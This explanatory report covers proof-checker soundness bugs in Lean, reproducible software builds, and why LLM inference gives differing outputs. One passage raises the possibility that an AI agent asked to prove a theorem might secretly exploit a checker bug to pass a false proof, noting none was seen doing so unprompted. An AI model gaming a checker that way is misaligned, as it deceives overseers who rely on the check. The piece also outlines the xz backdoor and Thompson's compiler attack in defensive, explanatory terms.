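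- On 10 August, Lean 4.33.0 came out with further kernel repairs.

In the 4.32.2 notes, Lean's developers (2026) warned that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator and advised anyone who handles possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. By contrast, the bug that Hulin found needed hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents.

The false Collatz proof also prompted a search for more bugs. The 4.33.0 notes (2026) list twelve kernel changes, including the repairs from July. Five fix definite soundness problems, two of which affected people who used Comparator without an outside checker such as nanoda. The other seven changes are mostly extra precautions.

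People have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, as its creator Lawrence Paulson pointed out when he discussed the Collatz episode in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

### Why a thousand reruns add nothing

If a thousand people had downloaded Kumar's file on 26 July and run it through Lean's official kernel, it would have accepted the disproof every time. The kernel is deterministic, so repeating the run could not have revealed the missing check.

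In a hypothetical example, when the kernel accepts a certain kind of AI-written proof, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the theorem is false and the proof passed because of a bug. Rerunning the check a thousand times leaves that chance unchanged, because the results would be the same whether or not the theorem is false. If a second checker that catches 99 out of every 100 false proofs the first one misses also accepts the proof, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. If the second checker shares half of the first one's bugs, the chance falls only to about 1 in 2,000.

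Repeated runs do protect against hardware faults and damaged downloads, which are unlikely to affect dozens of people in the same way. They would also expose a report of a check that never took place. The dozens of people who compiled the Riemann proof gave very good evidence that the export came from the published code and that Sutherland had reported the result honestly. Most of the evidence that the kernel's result was correct came from nanoda and the other independent checkers.

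The calculation above also assumes that whoever made the false proof was not targeting the second checker. If they were, they could search for one file that defeats both, and we could no longer multiply the probabilities. The Collatz file shows that such files exist. Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. The file still needed two distinct bugs, and that week's version of nanoda would have rejected it. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if people use current versions.

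Lean4Lean, which closely follows the official kernel, had the same bug and would have been a poor choice of second checker here.

Powerful AI models have also made soundness bugs easier to find. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Breitner (2026) reports that people had found very few such bugs for many years, but there was a short spike in 2026 in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Some people also worried that an AI agent asked to prove a hard theorem might quietly look for a bug in the checker instead. Breitner had seen no agent do this without an explicit request. The possibility is still a reason for an overseer to prefer several checkers, because an agent looking for a bug would be trying to produce a false proof that the chosen checker wrongly accepts.

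### Thirty-six checkers and 247 test proofs

Lean's developers responded in part by encouraging people to write more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests and compares them, listed 36 in late November 2026. Programmers have written them in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and Fortran, and one in the typesetting language TeX.

The Arena gives each checker 97 invalid proofs, which it should reject, and 150 valid ones, which it should accept. Another 30 or so are corner cases in which either answer is acceptable. A checker may decline a test if it doesn't support a Lean feature the test uses. Accepting an invalid proof counts most heavily against a checker in the ranking, because that mistake could let a false theorem through.

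Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs. The other 27 accepted none, though a few of those checkers gave no verdict on many of the proofs. The official kernel rejected all 97.

Six checkers, written in five programming languages, accepted one of the invalid proofs. Judging by their names, two pairs of these checkers each share a design, so the same mistake may have occurred in four separate designs. Writing a checker in a new language guards against faults in the old language's compiler, but two programmers can still misunderstand the same rule of Lean's logic. The full set of 36 checkers is not fully independent either. Con-ron, for example, is a translation of con-leche.

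Passing all 97 tests is also weaker evidence than it may appear. Carneiro explains that soundness bugs tend to be in places developers never tested because they did not think of the problem. A test suite mostly contains problems somebody has thought of, and the official kernel would presumably have passed a similar suite in early July.

The Arena also measures speed, and its largest valid test is Mathlib. Of the 36 checkers, 25 complete it. The fastest, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds and the slowest takes 53.5 minutes. The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes and nanoda takes 16.

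The Arena calculates these times by counting the instructions each checker executes and converting them at a fixed rate of 6 billion per second. The official kernel's 33.7 minutes therefore represent about 12 trillion instructions. Instruction counts vary much less from one computer to another than clock times do, so the figures are comparable between machines. However, they don't reflect the time a checker saves by splitting the work among many threads.

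### Con-leche, a checker with its own proof

Using more checkers and tests makes an undetected bug less likely but doesn't rule one out. Breitner wanted a checker that could not accept a false proof.

The first attempt began on 30 July, two days after the Collatz repair. Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a much simpler system based on set theory. For example, if the modified checker simplified one expression into another, it would also have to prove that both stood for the same set. Nobody would have had to trust the checker in general, because each accepted proof would have come with its own justification. It worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

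Con-leche instead relies on a single proof about its own code, which covers every file it might check. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof establishes that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means we can interpret every type in it as a set and every theorem as a true statement about those sets. No such interpretation makes 0 = 1 true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it.

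This does not make Con-leche slow. When de Moura announced it in October, it needed 69% as many instructions as the official kernel to check Mathlib, and it finished in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Its coverage is incomplete, however. It declined nine of the Arena's 247 tests, although it got none wrong.

A verified checker still depends on some assumptions. One is that the set theory used in the proof is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. Another is that the proof about con-leche is valid. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, which is slightly circular because con-leche is supposed to protect against bugs in that kernel. Running other checkers on the proof can reduce this worry. One of the Arena's large tests is named con-leche and appears to contain the checker's code and proof, and many checkers, including nanoda, accept it.

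Trusting a check also means assuming that the running program does what its source code specifies. The compiler, which turns that code into machine instructions, could make a mistake, and so could the runtime, the supporting software that handles things like memory and large numbers. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then proved with a tool called Aeneas that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof that gets past both checkers would probably need matching faults in the compilers or runtimes of two different languages.

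Faults can occur outside Lean's kernel. The security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that Lean 4.33.1 could display a check mark beside a bogus proof of that theorem. Alpöge's archive used the same version of Lean. This gives extra weight to the acceptances by nanoda, which is written in Rust, and by con-leche, which Sutherland's instructions build with version 4.36.0.

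In the Riemann episode, Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran the checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An overseer might reasonably ask whether this was an outside check at all. Claude's involvement would have been a serious weakness if the checks had depended on judgement, such as whether an argument looked convincing. But Sutherland published the files, the hashes and the commands, so anyone who distrusts Claude can run the commands by hand and use nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote.

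### Checking old proofs again after a repair

Discovering a soundness bug in a proof checker casts doubt on every proof the checker accepted. But people who kept the proofs can run them all through the repaired checker to find out which depended on the bug.

In the Arena's results, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel, which includes the repairs from July and August, accepts the whole Mathlib test. The current version of nanoda does too. So none of the theorems in that test needed the loopholes that the developers closed, and nobody had to reread any proofs to establish this.

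The developers also turned the bug into a permanent test. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* contains an invalid proof with the same kind of fault as the Collatz file. In late November, 31 of the 36 checkers rejected the proof, including Lean4Lean, which had the same bug as the official kernel in July. Four gave no verdict, and one still accepted the proof.

Lean 4.35.0 made rechecking easier for ordinary users by adding the command `lake check`, which exports a project and replays it through the official kernel in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted instead of continuing with a wrong value. Version 4.33.0 had already made results more consistent between computers. Before then, the kernel stopped checking deeply nested proofs when it ran out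 of a certain kind of memory, and the amount available varied between machines. It now stops at a fixed depth, which users can raise.

Keeping the exported text as well as the compiled files makes it easier to recheck a proof years later. With the Riemann proof, a newer copy of Lean4Lean already failed on the older compiled library, but Sutherland's instructions use equally new software to check the export. Recording which version of which checker accepted a proof also helps, because after the July bugs, what nanoda's acceptance meant depended on whether the copy was a week old.

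If the repaired checker rejects an old proof, every later theorem that relies on it is also in doubt until someone finds another proof. Lean can find those theorems automatically, because each proof term contains the names of the earlier results it uses.

Papers without formal proofs are much harder to recheck. Three papers in OpenAI's October release, all without Lean code, have been retracted because of a sign error. A person or an AI model has to read the other papers without Lean code to find out whether any of them contain a similar mistake.

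## Rebuilding software from source and comparing the bits

A compiler turns a program's source code into a binary, a file of instructions for a processor. Most people install binaries that somebody else compiled. Even when the source is public, a user can learn about the binary by reading it only if the two correspond. The user can check this by compiling the source and comparing the result with the distributed file. If they match bit for bit, nobody added code to the distributed file during compilation or distribution, unless the user's own tools added the same code.

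In 2020, attackers altered a SolarWinds network-monitoring product during compilation, and the company signed the result and shipped it to customers. A reviewer who read the company's stored source code would have found nothing wrong. In *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, Cannon (2026) cites the case as a reason for PyPI, Python's main package index, to adopt a defined way of doing reproducible builds, which it still lacks.

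Users don't have to rebuild programs themselves. Several organisations can rebuild the same program and publish the hashes they get, so that an attacker has to compromise all of them as well as the original builder. In its June report, Reproducible Builds (2026) described a demonstration for the Linux distribution Debian, in which a tool called repro-threshold checks each package with two independent rebuilders before the computer installs it.

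### From source code to a matching hash

Malka and colleagues use the example of htop, a small program that shows what a computer is running. Nix, a tool for building and installing software, has a short recipe for it. A rebuild goes like this:

1. Get the source. The recipe names version 3.2.1 of htop and gives a hash of its source code, so a rebuilder can't start from different code without noticing.
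2. Recreate the environment. The recipe lists the tools and libraries that htop needs, and Nix fetches the exact versions. Debian records this information in a separate file for each package it builds.
3. Compile the program in a sandbox, which hides any other software on the computer that could affect the result.
4. Compute the hash of the output and compare it with the hash of the distributed file.
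5. If they differ, run diffoscope, a program that unpacks both files, including any archives inside them, and shows where they differ.

Nix treats a build as a function from its inputs to its output, much like a proof check. But a recipe can run any program, including a nondeterministic one. luj.fr's *Is NixOS truly reproducible?* (2025) gives a Nix recipe whose only command writes a random number to a file, so the output will usually differ between builds.

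Builds of real packages more often differ because build tools put the current date in their output. The usual remedy is a setting called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which gives the tools a fixed date to use instead. Nix's standard build process sets it, but a program that ignores the setting will still use the current date.

### A decade of Nix packages

Malka and colleagues took 29 snapshots of Nix's package collection, about four months apart, from March 2015 to December 2024. The collection grew from about 15,000 to about 110,000 packages over that period. They rebuilt the packages in every snapshot, for a total of 1,321,753 builds and 21,480 hours of build time.

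For each package, they downloaded the original source, compiler and libraries from Nix's public cache, an archive of past build results. They then compiled the package and compared the result with the original output in the cache. If a build failed, they retried it up to five times.

In 28 of the snapshots, between 99.34% and 99.95% of packages could be rebuilt. The exception was the July 2015 snapshot, at 67.24%, where 5,119 packages failed because of the same crash in `make`, a program that runs the steps of a build. That version of `make` had worked in 2015. Malka and colleagues traced the crash to an apparent change in Nix's sandbox, which no longer let `make` read the name of its terminal. Nix had fixed every input in the recipe, but the recipe did not include the sandbox, which also affected the result.

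Other builds failed because time had passed. Many packages run tests during a build, and some of the tests depend on the date. One test used a security certificate that expired in November 2021. The team examined 179 permanent failures by hand, and 44 involved the date. Another test failed on newer processors because the result of a calculation differed in the sixteenth decimal place, though the test passed on an older machine.

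The share of packages that were bitwise reproducible, meaning identical to the original in every bit, rose from 35% in 2015 to 93% in 2024, though not steadily. In June 2020 the share for Python packages fell from 96% to 6% because an update to pip, Python's installer, had changed how it compiled files. That one change made about 3,000 packages unreproducible, but the share was back at 96% by the next snapshot.

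In the last snapshot, 70% of the unreproducible packages belonged to the programming language Haskell, whose compiler did not give the same output every time. The compiler's developers have since added an option that fixes this, but it is off by default because it makes compilation slightly slower. Nix had not adopted it by October 2025.

To find other causes, Malka and colleagues searched diffoscope's output for almost 166,000 unreproducible packages:

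| What the search found in the differing files | Share of packages |
|---|---|
| The date of the build | 13.0% |
| Settings of the build machine, such as its number of processor cores | 4.3% |
| A build ID that changes every time | 1.7% |
| Details of the operating system | 0.8% |

The search was fairly crude and found at least one of these causes in only 19.2% of the packages. For dates, it looked for the year of the rebuild in the changed lines, so it would miss a date stored as a count of seconds. The true share for dates is therefore probably higher than 13%.

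The high rebuildability figures depend on the cache, which supplied the original libraries for each package. The team rebuilt each package separately, so a failure in one could not affect the others. Anyone compiling everything from source would do much worse. Malka and colleagues calculated that in 18 of the 29 snapshots, an average of 35.6% of packages would have failed because a dependency had failed. In one snapshot, one failed build of dejagnu, a testing tool, would have blocked 51,405 other packages, although that build succeeded when the team retried it. The Nix community has discussed deleting part of the cache, which would make this problem matter much more in practice.

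The experiment has other limits. It left out packages whose original output was missing from the cache, some of which may never have compiled. It compiled each package only once if the first attempt succeeded, so a package that only sometimes matches could count as reproducible. It also cannot show why the rate rose. Malka and colleagues credit better compilers, repairs by people working on other Linux distributions, and monitoring by Nix's own maintainers, but they did not test these explanations separately.

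### What happens without a saved environment

Old software is harder to rebuild when nobody has kept its environment. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, rebuilds apps when it publishes them and checks whether the result is identical. According to the July report by Reproducible Builds (2026), Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this check between 2018 and 2026. They could still compile 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% passed again. Missing dependencies (other software the app needs) caused 76% of the compilation failures, and they often break old research code too.

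Rates are far lower where nobody has tried to make builds reproducible. Solarin tested 2,000 GitHub projects that use Docker, a tool that packages a program together with its environment. According to a February summary by Reproducible Builds (2026), only 56% of the projects could be built at all, and 2.7% of those gave identical results. Changing the build system's configuration raised the 2.7% to about 21%.

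### Debian's rule of May 2026

Debian has recommended since 2017 that packages build reproducibly. On 9 May 2026, its release team began blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing ones that have stopped being reproducible, from entering "testing", the collection that becomes Debian's next release. Gevers (2026) announced the change in *bits from the release team*, writing that "Debian must ship reproducible packages".

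In practice the rule is less strict, because packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now, and Gevers explained in a follow-up that maintainers may ask for exceptions. On the day the rule took effect, Levsen (2026) reported in *reproduce.debian.net* that rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of the packages in testing for the most common type of PC processor. Files from 512 source packages still failed. Levsen expects it to take "a few more years" before all of the roughly 42,000 source packages in a Debian release are reproducible on all eight of its processor types.

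Debian also runs a stress test, which deliberately changes build conditions to find out what affects the output. In mid-2026, Reproducible Builds listed a rate of 95.4% in this test for the same collection and processor type. A build passes the stress test if it gives the same output despite those changes, whereas the 97.2% is the share of builds that return the distributed file when a rebuilder recreates the recorded conditions. Gevers argues that matching the distributed file matters to users, because they want to know whether somebody can reproduce the binaries they actually run.

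These results are better than many specialists expected. Malka and colleagues quote a study based on interviews with 24 experts on reproducible builds, which concluded that "much of the industry believes [R-B] is out of reach". The reasons included the workload, a lack of support within organisations, and unhelpful communication with the projects that write the software. Nix and Debian have shown that high rates are technically possible in very large collections, but they haven't shown that the work takes little effort. Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility bugs that Debian contributors have fixed and 262 proposed repairs still waiting.

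### Whether the bits have to be identical

Malka and colleagues conclude from their results that a looser standard than identical bits may be unnecessary. Other researchers and companies want to check packages whose publishers never tried to make them reproducible, and most of those would fail an exact comparison.

Google's OSS Rebuild, announced in *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025), takes the second approach. It began with packages for Python, JavaScript and Rust, and Suozzo has since said it also covers Ruby and Debian. Before comparing a rebuilt package with the published one, OSS Rebuild normalises both by removing differences it treats as irrelevant, such as how the files were compressed. If the normalised versions match, it publishes a signed record of how it built the package.

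In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 PyPI releases, leaving out packages with parts compiled for a particular type of machine. OSS Rebuild produced a package for 56.5% of the releases, and 19.1% of those packages were identical to the published file. The researchers then applied their own tool, daleq4py, which uses explicit rules to decide which differences don't matter. It judged 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's packages equivalent to the originals, counting only those that came from the same source.

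The 19.1% is compatible with the 96% that Malka and colleagues found for Python packages in Nix, because the two studies made different comparisons. The Nix study compared Nix's builds with Nix's own earlier builds, using an environment that Nix had saved. Dietrich and colleagues compared rebuilds with files that many people had uploaded, often without recording how they made them. The Nix study shows what a well-organised distribution can achieve with its own builds, but it doesn't solve the problem of checking the files on PyPI today.

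Even a relaxed comparison, which converts files to a standard form before comparing them (canonicalization), rejects many packages. In *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025) collected 12,283 Java files that differed from their originals when rebuilt. OSS Rebuild's method made 9.48% of the files match, and the researchers' extended version raised this to 26.89%.

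Normalising may remove a difference that matters. Suppose a program stops trusting its built-in list of safe websites a year after its build date, and a comparison tool deletes build dates before comparing files. An attacker could switch off the list by changing the build date to 2015, and the tool would still report a match. Sharma and colleagues warn about such errors. An attacker can also read the tool's rules and look for somewhere to hide a change that the tool will ignore.

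When a check requires identical bits, almost all the mismatches it finds come from harmless things like dates. People who see thousands of them may stop investigating and miss the rare one that matters. Some files also contain a signature made with a key that the publisher used once and threw away, so nobody else can produce an identical file.

Identical bits are the better target for a distribution that controls its own builds, because comparing two hashes takes no judgement. For packages that other people have already published, a normalised comparison is often the best check available. A rebuilder that uses one should publish its normalisation rules and report "equivalent" separately from "identical", so that an overseer can decide which differences to accept.

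### Rebuilding a backdoor: the xz case

A matching rebuild shows that a binary came from the published source, but the source may itself be malicious. This happened in 2024 with xz, a compression library that almost all Linux distributions include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan, who had contributed to the project for about two years and become a maintainer, released two versions with a backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on other people's computers.

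The backdoor had two parts. The harmful machine code was in the project's public code repository, hidden in files that looked like test data. Only the release archive, the bundle of source files that distributions download, contained the script that extracted this code and inserted it into the library during the build. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

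Anyone who rebuilt the library from the release archive in the same environment as the distribution would also have run the script, and could have obtained the same backdoored library with a matching hash.

Sharma and colleagues argue that reproducible builds can prevent such attacks, because a user can compare the release archive with one generated from the repository. This comparison would have exposed the extra script in xz, but it only works if rebuilders treat the repository as the source. A mismatch is also less conclusive than Sharma and colleagues suggest, since release archives often contain generated files that are legitimately missing from the repository. Finding the right version to compare can be hard too. In a study of 2,984 Python packages that Reproducible Builds summarised in July, the usual method, which relies on version labels, failed for 15%.

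OSS Rebuild does not certify a package that contains code missing from the public repository. It also monitors what programs do during a build, which Suozzo says can help detect backdoors like the one in xz. A build that unpacks machine code from a test file is suspicious even if its output is reproducible. But if a maintainer puts an ordinary-looking security flaw in the repository, the package will pass both checks, and somebody has to find the flaw by reading or testing the code.

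### Thompson's compiler attack

In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack that leaves no trace in any source code. It was the subject of his Turing Award lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

The attack works because many compilers are written in the language they compile, so programmers use the existing binary to compile the next version. Thompson began with a harmless example. In C, `\v` stands for the vertical tab character, whose number is 11. To add `\v` to a compiler, a programmer first writes the number 11 in the compiler's source and compiles it. The new binary can now translate `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later binary still contains it.

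An attacker can use the same trick to hide a backdoor:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the program for logging in. When the compiler translates that program, this code inserts a secret password that always works.
2. The attacker adds a second piece of code, which recognises the compiler's own source. It inserts both pieces into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source and installs the resulting binary as the official compiler.
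4. The attacker deletes both pieces from the source, which is now clean.

From then on, anyone who compiles the clean source with the infected binary gets another infected binary. The attack doesn't appear in the source of the compiler or the login program. Rebuilding doesn't expose it either, because everyone who starts with the infected compiler gets the same infected files. Malka and colleagues took their compilers from the same cache as the original packages, so their experiment could not have detected this attack.

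Reproducible Builds reported in February that Ron and Monperrus had developed a way to run a compiler so that it also produces a cryptographic proof that the claimed compiler translated the claimed source. A user can check this proof without rebuilding anything. But if the claimed compiler inserts a backdoor, the compiled program will contain it and the proof will still be valid.

### Wheeler's diverse double-compiling

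David A. Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. It requires a second compiler that is unlikely to carry the same infection. Call the suspect compiler's binary A, its published source S, and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the test works as follows:

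1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. An infected compiler passes this step too, but a failure means that the build isn't deterministic or that S is not the right source, so the rest of the test would be hard to interpret.
2. Compile S with T, and call the result B. Its bits will normally differ from A's, because T translates the source in its own way. But B should behave as S specifies.
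3. Compile S with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is not infected, A and B are two translations of the same source, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Given S, A produces A and B produces C, so C should be identical to A. If A is infected and T is not, B is clean, so C is also clean and differs from A.

T can be slow or have faults, provided that it compiles S correctly and does not insert the same backdoor. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its assumptions and tried it on four compilers. One was GCC, which compiles much of the world's open-source software. Another was a small compiler with a planted backdoor, which the method exposed.

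The test works only if the compiler's output is deterministic. With Haskell's compiler in its default mode, C could differ from A even without tampering. A match shows only that A corresponds to S, so somebody still has to check S for malicious code.

An attacker who has infected both A and T in the same way can pass the test. Using several unrelated compilers as T makes this harder, just as independent checkers make it harder to pass off a false proof. Reproducible Builds also reported in February on pnut, a small C compiler that Laurent Huberdeau presented in a master's thesis on this subject. People can build pnut from readable source using any standard Unix shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Many shells were written independently, so an attacker would have to infect every one that a tester might choose.

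## Experiments on why the same AI computation gives different numbers

AI models use the same kind of arithmetic as the Nix test that failed because of a difference in the sixteenth decimal place. Producing a single word can take billions of calculations, many of which keep only two or three significant digits. A model given the same prompt twice often produces two different texts, even with all deliberate randomness switched off.

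Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, usually repeat a computation bit for bit if the conditions stay the same. But users can't see some of those conditions, such as how many other people are using the service at that moment. The common explanation that GPUs are inherently random is therefore mostly wrong.

### Why the order of addition matters

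Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates the consequence with two sums that ought to be equal:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20  gives 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)  gives 0.1
```

The computer keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to `1e20` (1 followed by 20 zeros) has no effect. If the large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1, the 0.1 survives. Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that moving the brackets in a sum can change the total, which never happens in ordinary arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

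A GPU changes how the numbers in a sum are grouped whenever it divides the sum among its cores. For example, it can add 100 numbers by giving 20 to each of five cores and then adding the five subtotals. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. A single core working from left to right stays at 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. Two cores with two numbers each get 1,000 and 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012. Both methods are deterministic, so each gives the same result every time it runs.

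### How one rounding difference changes a whole text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the software picks the token with the highest score, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. A tiny change in the scores usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is picked, and the model then continues from a different text.

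*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports one such change in the model Qwen3-8B, run with greedy decoding. At step 280, a token's score was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another. This reversed the ranking of two tokens, and the texts differed from there on. The scores were in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers of this size are 0.125 apart, so the score had changed by the smallest possible amount.

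When a model's wording changes between runs, its final answer often stays the same. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. The load changed the text of 790 solutions by one model and 484 by the other, but only 33 and 16 of the final answers. Each model's overall accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points. Confirming a test score may therefore not require identical text, although it is needed to confirm that a model wrote a particular text.

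### Sampling, racing cores and changing conditions

Most chatbots are designed to sample, which means picking at random among the likelier tokens. Recording the random seed makes the picks repeatable only if the model's probabilities also repeat. Otherwise, the same random number can select a different token.

A second cause is the atomic add, an operation that lets many cores add their results to the same place in memory. The hardware is guaranteed to count every contribution, but the order depends on which core finishes first. In the three-digit example, the total is 1,000 if the 1,000 arrives first and 1,010 if it arrives last. The same program can therefore give different answers on the same machine with the same inputs. This is real nondeterminism, so recording the settings would not let anyone repeat the result reliably.

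The third cause is a computation that is deterministic but not invariant. Its output repeats when all conditions stay the same but changes when a particular condition changes. AI software normally chooses how to split a sum based on the size of the job, the software version and the type of GPU. The size of the job depends on the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. A computation is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output, bit for bit, whatever else is in its batch. Most AI software is not batch-invariant by default, so the same request may get different answers at busy and quiet times.

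Engineers call the small programs that run on GPUs "kernels". These are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, so the rest of this section uses the term "GPU routines" instead.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab tested the popular theory that language models' outputs vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. It first multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and all the results were identical. It then multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, although each calculation was deterministic.

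The main experiment used Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download. The team sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

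The team then replaced the GPU routines with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The model and prompt had not changed, so this is strong evidence that varying batch sizes had caused the differences. If racing cores had caused them, removing the effect of batch size would not necessarily have helped.

Only the operations that add up many numbers needed new routines. One of these is attention, which combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text. For 1,000 tokens, a fast routine might split the sum into four blocks of 250, or a different number of blocks when the server is busier. The batch-invariant routine always uses blocks of 256, which gives three full blocks and one of 232. It can still divide the work among several cores, but it groups the additions the same way each time.

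### What determinism costs

With Thinking Machines Lab's new routines, a server that normally answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds took 55 seconds, then 42 after the team improved the routine for attention. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the server's output per second fell by 56%.

Later systems reduced the slowdown considerably. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on a large model, describes batch-invariant routines for both training and use. For attention, DeepSeek wrote one routine that keeps each text on a single core and another that spreads it over several. Both add numbers in the same order, so the software can switch to whichever is faster without changing any bits of the result. DeepSeek describes the overall slowdown as minimal.

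Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that results differ because the software switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of routine before the server starts. Qi and colleagues keep the ordinary routines but always give them inputs of the same shape, by fixing the number of requests in a batch and padding each request to a standard length.

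| Method | Time compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | 2.1 times |
| Thinking Machines Lab, improved version | 1.6 times |
| Batch-invariant mode of vLLM, in Qi and colleagues' tests | 2.2 to 2.5 times |
| Qi and colleagues' fixed batches, in vLLM | 1.05 to 1.07 times |
| Xin and colleagues' Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

vLLM is a widely used program for running language models. The rows come from different models, GPUs and workloads, so small differences between them mean little. Xin and colleagues also measured the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, and found that these took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. The most extreme ratios came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

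Padding can add a lot of processing time when a server has few requests. *CoRun* (2026) also pads the work to repeatable shapes, but processes new prompts one at a time. In Qi and colleagues' version of CoRun, four requests took more than three times as long as with ordinary batching, partly because the system padded the batch to 256 places.

A mode labelled deterministic may not be deterministic in every situation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang with different batches, with prompts cut into pieces, and with stored results from earlier requests. They also compared scores computed token by token with scores for the same text computed all at once. With Llama 3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched every time. One configuration of SGLang's mode matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between the token-by-token and all-at-once scores. With Gemma 3-4B,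 all four configurations tested had mismatches in every kind of test.

Qin and colleagues then built their own system, Vosti, and used proof software to verify that its scores for a text don't depend on such conditions. Vosti passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler for the GPU routines works correctly. In their tests, Vosti produced text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but was slower than ordinary serving. They point out that a deterministic system can still compute something other than the intended model.

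### Recording the conditions instead of changing the software

If the computation is already deterministic, a cheaper approach is to leave the software alone and write down the conditions. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The experiments used unmodified vLLM and another common program, with no settings to force determinism. Runs gave identical bits when these conditions stayed the same:

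- the model of GPU
- the AI model's weights (its learned numbers) and their number format
- the number of GPUs and how they share the AI model
- the versions of all the software, including any custom GPU routines
- the batch size at each step

Most of these stay fixed while a server is running. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one whole number per step. If a server mixes new prompts with half-finished answers in one batch, it also has to record the type and length of each text.

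Cankaya also varied the conditions one at a time, with every run processing the same fixed text to keep early differences from compounding. Adding requests to a batch usually changed the results for the first request, depending on how many were added but never on their content. With prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the number of requests also had no effect while the model was reading the prompt, apparently because the software always split the sums the same way. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of Nvidia's CUDA software changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, whereas moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

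Two A100 GPUs from different cloud companies gave identical results, so manufacturing differences between individual chips did not matter. The type of GPU usually did. Cankaya ran one prompt ten times on each of several types and measured the distance between the model's internal values, where 0 means no difference:

| | A100 | A40 | H100 and H200 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.450 |
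| A40 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.576 |
| H100 and H200 | 0.526 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.456 |
| L40S | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0.456 | 0 |

Cankaya attributes all the differences to changes in chip architecture, but the A100 and A40 both belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation. Records should therefore include the exact GPU model, not only its generation.

Only operations that use atomic adds truly varied between Cankaya's runs. Some models store their weights as small whole numbers to save memory, and a few of the routines that convert these back to floating-point numbers use atomic adds. The same version of Qwen3-8B gave identical results across runs with one conversion routine but not with another. Cankaya concludes that running a model on Nvidia GPUs with this software is deterministic unless it uses atomic adds.

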